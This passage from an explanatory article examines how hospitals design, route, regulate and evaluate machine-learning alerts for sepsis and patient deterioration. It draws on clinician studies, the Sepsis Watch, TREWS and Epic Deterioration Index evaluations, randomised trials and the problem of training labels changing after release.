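Scores can also fluctuate without good reason. If the threshold is 30% and a patient's score moves between 29% and 31% every few minutes, the alert keeps switching on and off. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting these crossings and measuring how fast each patient's score changes within ten-minute windows. When predicting dangerous potassium and glucose levels, a general-purpose language model ranked patients about as well as some conventional models, but its scores fluctuated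 far more. Stability alone doesn't make a score useful, because a score that never changed would be perfectly stable even as a patient got worse. A hospital can reduce the switching by turning an alert on at 30% and off only below 20%, but some alerts will then stay on too long.

### What explanations changed

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested ways of explaining a model's recommendations with 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician made treatment decisions for four past sepsis patients, the first without a model and the others with recommendations for fluids and vasopressors. One recommendation was plain text, one came with a chart of the features behind it, and one came with a ranking of alternative treatments. The researchers picked cases in which the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

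Clinicians rated the recommendation with the feature chart 0.83 points more useful than plain text on a seven-point scale. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% without a recommendation. They also rated cases with the ranked alternatives about a point harder than cases without a model, perhaps because they had more to consider. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain part of these differences. Nobody knows which treatments were right, so the study can't show whether any extra thought improved the clinicians' choices.

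Explanations that pointed out something unusual were more useful in the 2026 study. One display listed the features that made a patient unlike similar patients and the features that made her typical. Five doctors saw this display for a woman with a history of heart valve disease. Four of them looked for more evidence about her heart and decided that the disease had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. The researchers saw no effect from the list of typical features. Five doctors are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that experts learn little from a list of features they already expected.

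### Declining to predict

In the 2026 study, some displays gave no recommendation for a treatment that fewer than 10 of the 100 most similar patients had received. This was statistically prudent but frustrated doctors who wanted help with those treatments. One said the display had the potential to be the most useful but never provided an answer. Some doctors also abandoned a plan when they saw how few colleagues had chosen it. A treatment can be rare because it is dangerous or because it is new, so a display that withholds a prediction should include the reason and a note that missing data are not evidence against the treatment.

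Declining to predict also leaves some patients without a warning, as with the early sepsis cases for which Epic advises against using its scores. AHRQ, the US government agency for health care quality research, describes a programme that switched off sepsis alerts just after surgery, when vital signs often resemble those of sepsis. That probably prevented many false alarms, but staff then had to spot any real sepsis in those hours without an alert. The screen should show "no prediction" rather than a blank or a reassuring green, and the hospital should decide in advance who checks these patients.

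Some researchers train a second model to decide which cases to leave to people. In its simplest form, the rule sends a case to the clinician when

expected error of clinician + cost of clinician's time < expected error of model.

The rule depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the invented hospital that phones patients after discharge compares its model with its nurse.

| | Right about readmission (label) | Right about unmet need (target) |
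|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 60% |
| Nurse | 65% | 80% |

A routing rule trained on readmission would leave every case to the model, while one trained on need would send every case to the nurse if her time cost little. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed methods that combine human and model decisions and concluded that many assumptions common to these methods are unlikely to hold when the label is a proxy. Clinicians also have information that the routing model lacks, which makes it hard to predict when they will do better.

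A fixed rule is safer when the label is doubtful. For example, the hospital could have a nurse review every patient with missing blood tests, a recent operation or a condition absent from the training data. This may be less efficient, but it doesn't rely on the proxy to determine who is right.

### Before or after the clinician's own judgment

Seeing a score first may anchor clinicians' judgment, but they may ignore it if they have already made up their minds. In the 2023 study, the recommendations never influenced seven of the 24 clinicians, who often already felt sure of their own assessment. Some doctors in the 2026 study still wanted to look at the patient's data themselves first, and to see the model's list of unusual features only if the patient wasn't improving. The neurosurgeons described earlier read each brain scan alone before they saw a prediction, and their accuracy rose afterwards,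 so clinicians don't always ignore advice after making a first judgment.

Whether the score should appear before or after a clinician records a judgment depends on whether anyone is already considering the problem. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home can rate the outcome "unlikely", "possible" or "likely" before the software shows its estimate. This takes a few seconds and gives the hospital an independent judgment to compare with the score later. An alert about a patient nobody is watching has to come before the clinician's judgment, because its purpose is to get someone to look.

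Even then, warnings are difficult to time well. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed staff who used a sepsis warning system at Duke University Hospital. Emergency doctors found a warning useful only in a short period after they had assessed the patient but before they had diagnosed sepsis or finished ordering treatment.

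### A prompt to examine or an automatic order

Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alerts and 20 of the patients have sepsis. If each alert automatically started antibiotics, up to 80 patients would get drugs they didn't need. If each alert prompted a five-minute examination, staff would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes on the 80 false alarms and would start treatment slightly later in the 20 patients with sepsis. The examination could also reveal a different problem, such as a clot in the lung or a loose oxygen sensor.

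Clinicians often want to examine the patient anyway. In the 2023 study, 11 of the 24 said they would gather more evidence at the bedside, for example with an ultrasound scan or by raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responded. One said he would do both if the model disagreed with him about fluids. The Maryland trial's main outcome, how soon staff take a patient's vital signs after a score rises, fits this approach.

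Automatic orders make more sense for low-risk actions, such as repeating a blood pressure reading. Automatic orders for cultures and antibiotics would also help create the Sepsis-3 label that the model is meant to predict.

Automatic refusals are harder to justify than automatic orders because a patient who is wrongly refused may never get the examination that would reveal the mistake. A low score shouldn't prevent a worried nurse from calling the rapid response team.

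Software can influence doctors by mentioning a treatment, even if it doesn't recommend it. For one patient in the 2026 study, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine of them prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them. Mentioning a treatment could help if doctors had overlooked a good option, or do harm if the option was a bad one. Designers should therefore choose which options to list as carefully as they would choose a recommendation.

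### Who receives the alert

Duke's Sepsis Watch sends its warnings to a nurse instead of the doctor treating the patient. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier alerts at the hospital had exhausted staff without improving outcomes. The new system started in the emergency department in November 2018. A neural network updated each patient's risk every hour, and a separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the hospital's definition of sepsis.

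A rapid response nurse saw the results on a tablet, read the patient's chart and phoned the attending emergency doctor about anyone who had sepsis or was at high risk of it. The nurse moved a patient to the treatment list only after the doctor had independently reviewed the case and agreed that the patient probably had sepsis. The nurse then checked that staff completed each treatment step on time.

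The team set the threshold partly by how much work one nurse could do, with a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk, so the nurse had roughly one call every 70 minutes and time to read a chart between calls.

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses were generally positive. They had learned to open calls by mentioning something from the chart and asking whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis, which showed that they had done more than read out a score. The doctors were less enthusiastic. One said every call was a disruption, and another complained that a call came about an hour after each blood culture he ordered. That is only his impression, but the model's inputs did include signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Some nurses found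 it hard to challenge doctors they had never met, and a busy doctor might not answer for an hour or two.

The interviewers worked at Duke, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop the system, so the criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) discloses that Duke Health paid for Sepsis Watch and that outside foundations and funds supported a separate evaluation by the research institute Data & Society.

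Routing alerts through a nurse also takes staff time. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of it, not counting students and other trainees. Centralising the work can reduce the number of staff needed to run it. In the programme AHRQ describes, a remote team needed fewer than half as many staff as on-site teams. But a remote nurse can't see whether a patient looks ill, so someone at the bedside still has to check.

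*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions transfer to other patients, but not whether the phone calls would work between other nurses and doctors. Duke has kept the approach for newer software. Since May 2025, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, a model for deterioration has sent about 8.7 notifications a day to a charge nurse on the patient response team. Nurses may also be able to contribute more than alert reviews. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* discusses a 2025 trial that reported lower hospital mortality with an early-warning system that draws on nurses' insights.

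### The cost of disagreeing

Many hospitals require staff to respond to every alert. The clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed described this as closer to paperwork than to the pause for thought it is supposed to create. Their existing sepsis alert often fired after treatment had started, and staff then had to record that they were already treating the patient or explain why they had taken no action. They could silence it for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it fired again. One emergency doctor already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour and treated additional inaccurate alerts as background noise.

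People can also lean towards accepting alerts when dismissing them takes more effort. Suppose a ward gets 40 alerts a day and 32 are false. If accepting an alert takes five seconds and dismissing it requires a one-minute note, dismissing the false ones takes 32 minutes, while accepting all 40 takes less than four.

Fear of blame can also make it harder for clinicians to disagree with the score. One Sepsis Watch nurse recalled that doctors at first asked whether the calls were related to lawsuits. They worried that they might be sued if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. A hospital that wants honest disagreement should explain who will see the reasons clinicians record for disagreeing and how it will use them.

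Accepting and dismissing an alert should take the same effort, such as one tap on a short list of reasons. The hospital can then ask clinicians to explain a random sample of both more fully. The form should also allow for partial agreement. Half of the clinicians in the 2023 study took only parts of the model's advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids but waiting before starting vasopressors. A form with only "accept" and "reject" would record many of those decisions wrongly.

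### Rewriting an alert

In a hypothetical hospital, the software shows a nurse the message "Sepsis risk 78. HIGH." for a patient who had bowel surgery that morning. A more useful message might look like this:

| Part of the display | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| Label and horizon | Chance of meeting the Sepsis-3 definition within the next 4 hours |
| Estimate | About 20 in 100 recent patients with this score did so |
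| What changed | The score rose after a doctor ordered a blood culture at 13:10 |
| Reasons for doubt | Surgery this morning can also cause a fast pulse and fever. No lactate result yet |
| Next question | Does she look ill, and is there a likely source of infection? |
| Response | Sepsis likely; another cause more likely; already treating; cannot examine her now |

The display no longer shows the 78, because it was never a probability and a nurse could easily have read it as one. The third line is a warning that the score may reflect a colleague's suspicion rather than a new change in the patient. The display doesn't mention antibiotics, because naming a treatment could make staff more likely to give it before they have examined the patient. If the nurse taps "cannot examine her now", the alert goes to a named colleague.

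This version takes longer to read. One clinician who tried SepsisLab warned about giving too much information at once and suggested presenting it in steps. The hospital could show the first two lines and the next question on the nurse's phone and put the rest one tap away. It would still have to test the new alert against the old one, because a display that seems clearer to its designers may only slow people down.

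### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that person independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

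To qualify for the exemption from device regulation, software must make a meaningful check of its output possible, but the hospital doesn't have to have someone check every output. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's intended use, its inputs, the algorithm's logic and the data behind it, and flag relevant information that is missing for a particular patient. In the 2026 version of its guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent alarms fit the exemption poorly because a clinician with minutes to act may have no time to review anything.

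The Sepsis Watch team worked with regulatory officials to make sure their system counted as decision support. The team also prioritized the model's performance over its interpretability. A nurse could read the chart and a doctor could examine the patient, but neither could follow how the network reached its score. A team building something similar today shouldn't assume that a doctor's approval is enough to qualify for the exemption for decision support.

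The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

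These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

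Neither set of rules specifies a minimum review time or a way to measure whether reviews work. A hospital could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper with a good manual, a training course and an override button, even if nobody used the button.

### Can human review become a rubber stamp?

Critics of "human in the loop" designs object that the human may approve whatever the software proposes, and the experiments with wrong advice described earlier show that this can happen. But in the two studies of treatment recommendations, experienced intensive care clinicians rejected much of the advice, and some ignored all of it. They had strong views of their own, and nobody was judging them by how often they agreed with the software. Their results may not apply to an insurer's reviewer who has a quota to meet and doesn't see the patient.

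The rate at which reviewers agree with a model doesn't show whether they are really reviewing its recommendations. If a model makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject ten, both agree with the model 90% of the time, even if one rejected the ten wrong recommendations and the other rejected ten correct ones.

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
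|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 |
| Reviewer B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

Both agree with the model 90% of the time. Reviewer A catches nearly all its errors, while reviewer B does no better than someone who rejects one recommendation in ten at random. The useful measure is

P(reject | recommendation wrong) − P(reject | recommendation right),

which is 89 percentage points for A and zero for B.

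A hospital can estimate this by mixing recommendations with known errors into practice cases, or by following up a random sample of real decisions. Either way, it has to judge errors by the target rather than the label. The practice cases should also include information the model lacks, such as a nurse's description of how the patient looks. Otherwise they test only whether the reviewer can outperform the model using the same data.

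If reviewers do no better than B, the cause may be something the hospital can fix, such as too many cases, no access to the patient, or a manager who questions every override. If fixing those problems doesn't improve the result, the hospital shouldn't count the review as a safeguard. It should either use the model only where a wrong output does little harm or stop using the model.

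## Testing the effect on care and watching the label after release

A sound label and a carefully designed alert may not improve patients' outcomes. Nercessian and colleagues point out that a risk model affects outcomes only through what people do after seeing its predictions, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help patients.

Suppose that each month a model flags 40 ward patients who would otherwise deteriorate. Staff have already recognised the problem in half of them. They act on 60% of the alerts for the rest, and acting prevents a quarter of the events. The number of events prevented is

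40 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 3.

A better model that flagged 44 such patients would prevent 3.3 events, while persuading staff to act on 90% of the alerts would prevent 4.5. Tests on past records measure only how many such patients a model flags. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), for example, compared three proprietary AI warning scores with three simple public ones on records from seven hospitals. Such a comparison can show which score ranks patients best, but not which would save the most lives.

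### Running the model in silence

The easiest way to test a model on live data is to run it without showing anyone its scores, as Dutta and colleagues did with a sepsis model. This reveals faults that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late or more alerts than one nurse could answer. Because the unseen scores can't change who gets tested or treated, the hospital can fairly measure the model's accuracy under its current care.

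Reviewers can also read the charts of patients whom the model would have flagged and count how many had a problem that staff hadn't yet noticed. If there are hardly any, the alert would add little and the hospital can stop testing it. Silent running can rule out some useless models this way, but it can't show that a model is useful, because nobody acts on the model's predictions.

### Before and after the alerts start

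Many hospitals then switch the alerts on and compare outcomes with those of earlier patients. This comparison can show a large harm or no change at all, but it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of new staff, a milder winter or better treatment introduced at the same time.

Alerts can also change who counts as having sepsis, so mortality among sepsis patients can fall even if no lives are saved. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts than without them. But alerts can also lead to more testing, which can find milder cases. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* cites a study in which clinicians ordered more blood cultures and lactate tests after an alert system started. Suppose that before the alerts, 14 of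 100 sepsis patients die. If the extra tests then add 25 mild cases, none of them fatal, and the other 14 patients still die, mortality falls to 14 in 125, or 11.2%, which is a relative drop of 20%.

### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

A large study of alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. According to The Hospitalist, the index predicts a combined outcome of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the New Jersey health system RWJBarnabas used it. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 variables, and a score above 60 sent a notification to the response team's phones. The software sent no notifications for patients who were already in intensive care or receiving comfort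 care, or who had triggered a response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients, in-hospital deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. The share of stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.76, so part of the fall reflects differences between the earlier and later patients. Applied to the original 23.1%, the adjusted ratio implies mortality of about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5. Pennic describes the result as an 18% reduction in mortality, but that figure is for the odds of death, and the reduction in deaths is closer to 14%.

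Even a 3.3-point drop in mortality is a lot to attribute to the additional calls. About 12 more stays per 100 patients included a call, so calls would have had to prevent a death in more than one in four of those stays. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and notifications to the team. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the health system piloted the tool from May 2023 and adjusted its approach as it expanded. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole programme than for the score.

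In-hospital mortality in the high-risk group could also fall without patients living longer. If nurses started measuring vital signs more often, more patients with mild illness might have crossed 60, which would lower the group's mortality just as extra testing does in sepsis. And a response-team visit can lead to a conversation about dying, after which a patient may go home or to a hospice. A death there would not count as an in-hospital death, although the patient lived no longer. Counting all deaths within 30 or 90 days would avoid the second problem.

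Mortality among patients just below the threshold is a partial check. If it fell as much over the same period, a general improvement in care would be a likely explanation. But these patients were on the same wards, with the same newly trained staff, so the programme could have helped them too.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a stricter version of this comparison, called regression discontinuity, in four units of one hospital. Patients just above and below the alert threshold should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold. The study's main outcome was also escalation of care, which included response-team calls. The total is hard to interpret because an alert can prompt a call or prevent the crisis that would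 have led to one.

### Promptly answered sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals in a prospective study published in 2022. Physician's Weekly reports that the analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Among patients also flagged as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points.

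All these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with late or absent ones. It did not compare care with and without TREWS. The reasons for a slow response may also affect survival. In a hypothetical hospital, 500 patients have obvious sepsis and 15% of them die, while 500 have a confusing illness and 25% die. Doctors confirm 80% of alerts within three hours for the first group and 40% for the second. Mortality is then 18.3% among patients with a prompt confirmation and 22.5% among the others, even if the alerts don't change any patient's outcome.

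The researchers adjusted for severity and how patients presented, but health records only partly capture how confusing a case looked. The study could also understate the benefit if doctors responded fastest to the patients most likely to die. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which overstates what a comparison without random assignment can establish. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system, Medical Xpress (2022) reported.

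In a letter dated 30 April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared the company's Sepsis Flagging Device as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. This route doesn't in itself require proof that a device reduces deaths. Under the indications for use published by Innolitics (2026), the device is an aid and not the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis, and it is not for monitoring response to treatment. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that no earlier FDA-cleared AI device detected sepsis before clinicians suspected it. The claim that this device does so needs testing against a recognition proxy.

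### Introducing a model in steps

A health system with several hospitals can start the alerts at different times and compare hospitals with and without them in the same month. This controls for trends that affect all the hospitals. Kaiser Permanente introduced its deterioration alerts at 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Remote nurses reviewed each alert before contacting a response team. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert with the system in place, compared with 20.4% of similar patients without it. This measure has an advantage over in-hospital mortality because it includes deaths after discharge. But if the best-prepared hospitals start the alerts first, their better care can still look like an effect of the model.

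In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start the intervention at different times, in random order. Manz and colleagues used this design to test whether predictions of death within 180 days could prompt cancer clinicians to talk with patients about their goals and wishes. Clinicians received weekly emails with lists of high-risk patients and comparisons with their peers, followed by text reminders. In the longer-term results, published in 2023, the share of high-risk patients' visits that included these conversations rose from about 3% to about 13%. Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from about 10% to 8%. There was no clear change in hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital or use of intensive care near the end of life.

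The prompts clearly changed what clinicians did, and probably spared some patients late treatment. Because the prompts came with peer comparisons and reminders, the trial can't show how much the predictions themselves contributed. A recorded conversation also doesn't guarantee that a patient later received the care she wanted.

### What a randomised trial can settle

Nercessian and colleagues describe two ways to randomise. One gives some patients or clinicians access to the model and measures its effect on everyone. The other enrols only patients the model flags and randomly assigns the action, such as a nurse's visit. The second design needs fewer patients and shows whether the action helps those who are flagged, but it doesn't show what happens to those the model misses.

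Random assignment accounts for trends over time and for differences between patients, including unrecorded ones, but it doesn't correct a poorly chosen outcome measure. If a hospital trains a model to predict readmission and then runs a trial that counts only readmissions, it won't learn whether patients managed at home. The trial's outcome measure should be closer to the clinical goal than the training label is. For the invented discharge programme, that means phoning patients in both groups to ask whether they have the help they need.

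Process measures, such as time to antibiotics, fall between the two. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured the alerts' effects in practice. In a Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster treatment is encouraging, but the review reported significantly better patient outcomes in only two of the three studies.

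Some trials have found fewer deaths. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial mentioned earlier, of a warning system that draws on nurses' records, covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The system may partly detect that a nurse is already worried, but passing that concern on to a doctor could still save a life.

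In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), doctors received warnings about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Among the trial's 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the control group.

Other alerts have made little difference. In a trial that Kollef and colleagues reported in 2014, deterioration alerts for 571 ward patients either went to a rapid response team or stayed hidden. About 18% of each group went to intensive care, and between 7% and 8% died. Patients in the alert group went home about a day sooner. The trial was too small to exclude a modest effect on deaths, and its software is now outdated. Still, it shows that sending an accurate alert to a response team doesn't reliably produce a large benefit.

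### How the label changes after release

The result of a successful trial applies to the model, staff and records as they were at the time. Each of these can change, and changes in the label are easy to miss because the name of the database column stays the same.

| What changed | What the hospital might see | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coders received new instructions | Diagnoses jump on one date, but test results don't | Charts from before and after that date |
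| Alerts prompted more testing | More tests, a smaller share of them positive, milder cases | Severity of illness at diagnosis |
| A committee revised the definition | Cases rise or fall in every department at once | Both definitions applied to the same patients |
| Another hospital began sharing records | More readmissions, mostly elsewhere | Rates with the new source left out |

In the invented heart failure example, the code identified half of all cases and appeared in the records of 6.0% of patients. If a campaign for better coding raised its sensitivity to 65%, 7.5% of patients would have the code, even though the disease had become no more common. The model would then seem to underestimate risk. A team that retrained it without checking why would raise many patients' scores and could send the nurse more people than she has time to see.

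Alerts can also create their own labels. The Epic index counts a response-team call as deterioration, and its alerts go to response teams. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients would have had one of the index's outcomes without an alert. If the alert leads to calls for half of the other 70, the database will record 65 outcomes, and the share of correct alerts will appear to rise from 30% to 65%. Conversely, an alert that prevents the event will look wrong. Both can happen on the same ward, so a hospital can't tell from the label alone whether the model has improved.

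Clinicians' responses to alerts are useful for monitoring, but they aren't independent labels. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The alert may have influenced some of these judgments, and the system also learns from clinicians' behaviour over time. Even an accurate alert can't do much good if staff rarely acknowledge it, and the 2026 commentary reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

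The best check is to repeat the chart review from the original label audit, with both flagged and unflagged patients in each new sample. But reviewers would need about 250 coded charts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% in the share of codes that are correct. A hospital that reviews 50 a quarter would take more than a year to collect them, so it should also watch for sudden changes in testing and coding, which show up sooner.

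### Retraining or withdrawing the model

Retraining makes sense when the label still means what it did but patients or treatments have changed. If the label's meaning has changed, the team should first restore the old definition or audit the new one. The team should also correct labels that the alerts helped to create.

A retrained model may flag different people, so the earlier trial's results may not apply to it. Nercessian and colleagues consider a full trial of every new version infeasible. They propose reusing earlier trial data on patients whom both versions flag and concentrating recruitment on those whom only the new version flags. In simulated breast-screening trials, this reduced the number of new participants by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. The method requires both trials to measure the same outcome in the same way, and clinicians to respond similarly to the two versions.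 A new training label may leave too little overlap between the two flagged groups for the method to save much.

Hospitals should decide before release what would make them withdraw a model and who has the authority to do it. Good grounds include a large enough trial that finds no worthwhile benefit, a chart review showing that the label fails in a group the model is meant to serve, and a vendor's refusal to explain a change to the label. If staff ignore most alerts, the hospital could change the alert threshold or send the alerts to someone else, but it should set a date for switching them off if that doesn't help.

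Withdrawing the model is also risky, because nurses who have relied on its alerts for two years may have stopped making some of their own checks. The hospital should restart those checks before it switches the alerts off, and then monitor deaths and late transfers to intensive care as closely as it did when it introduced the model.
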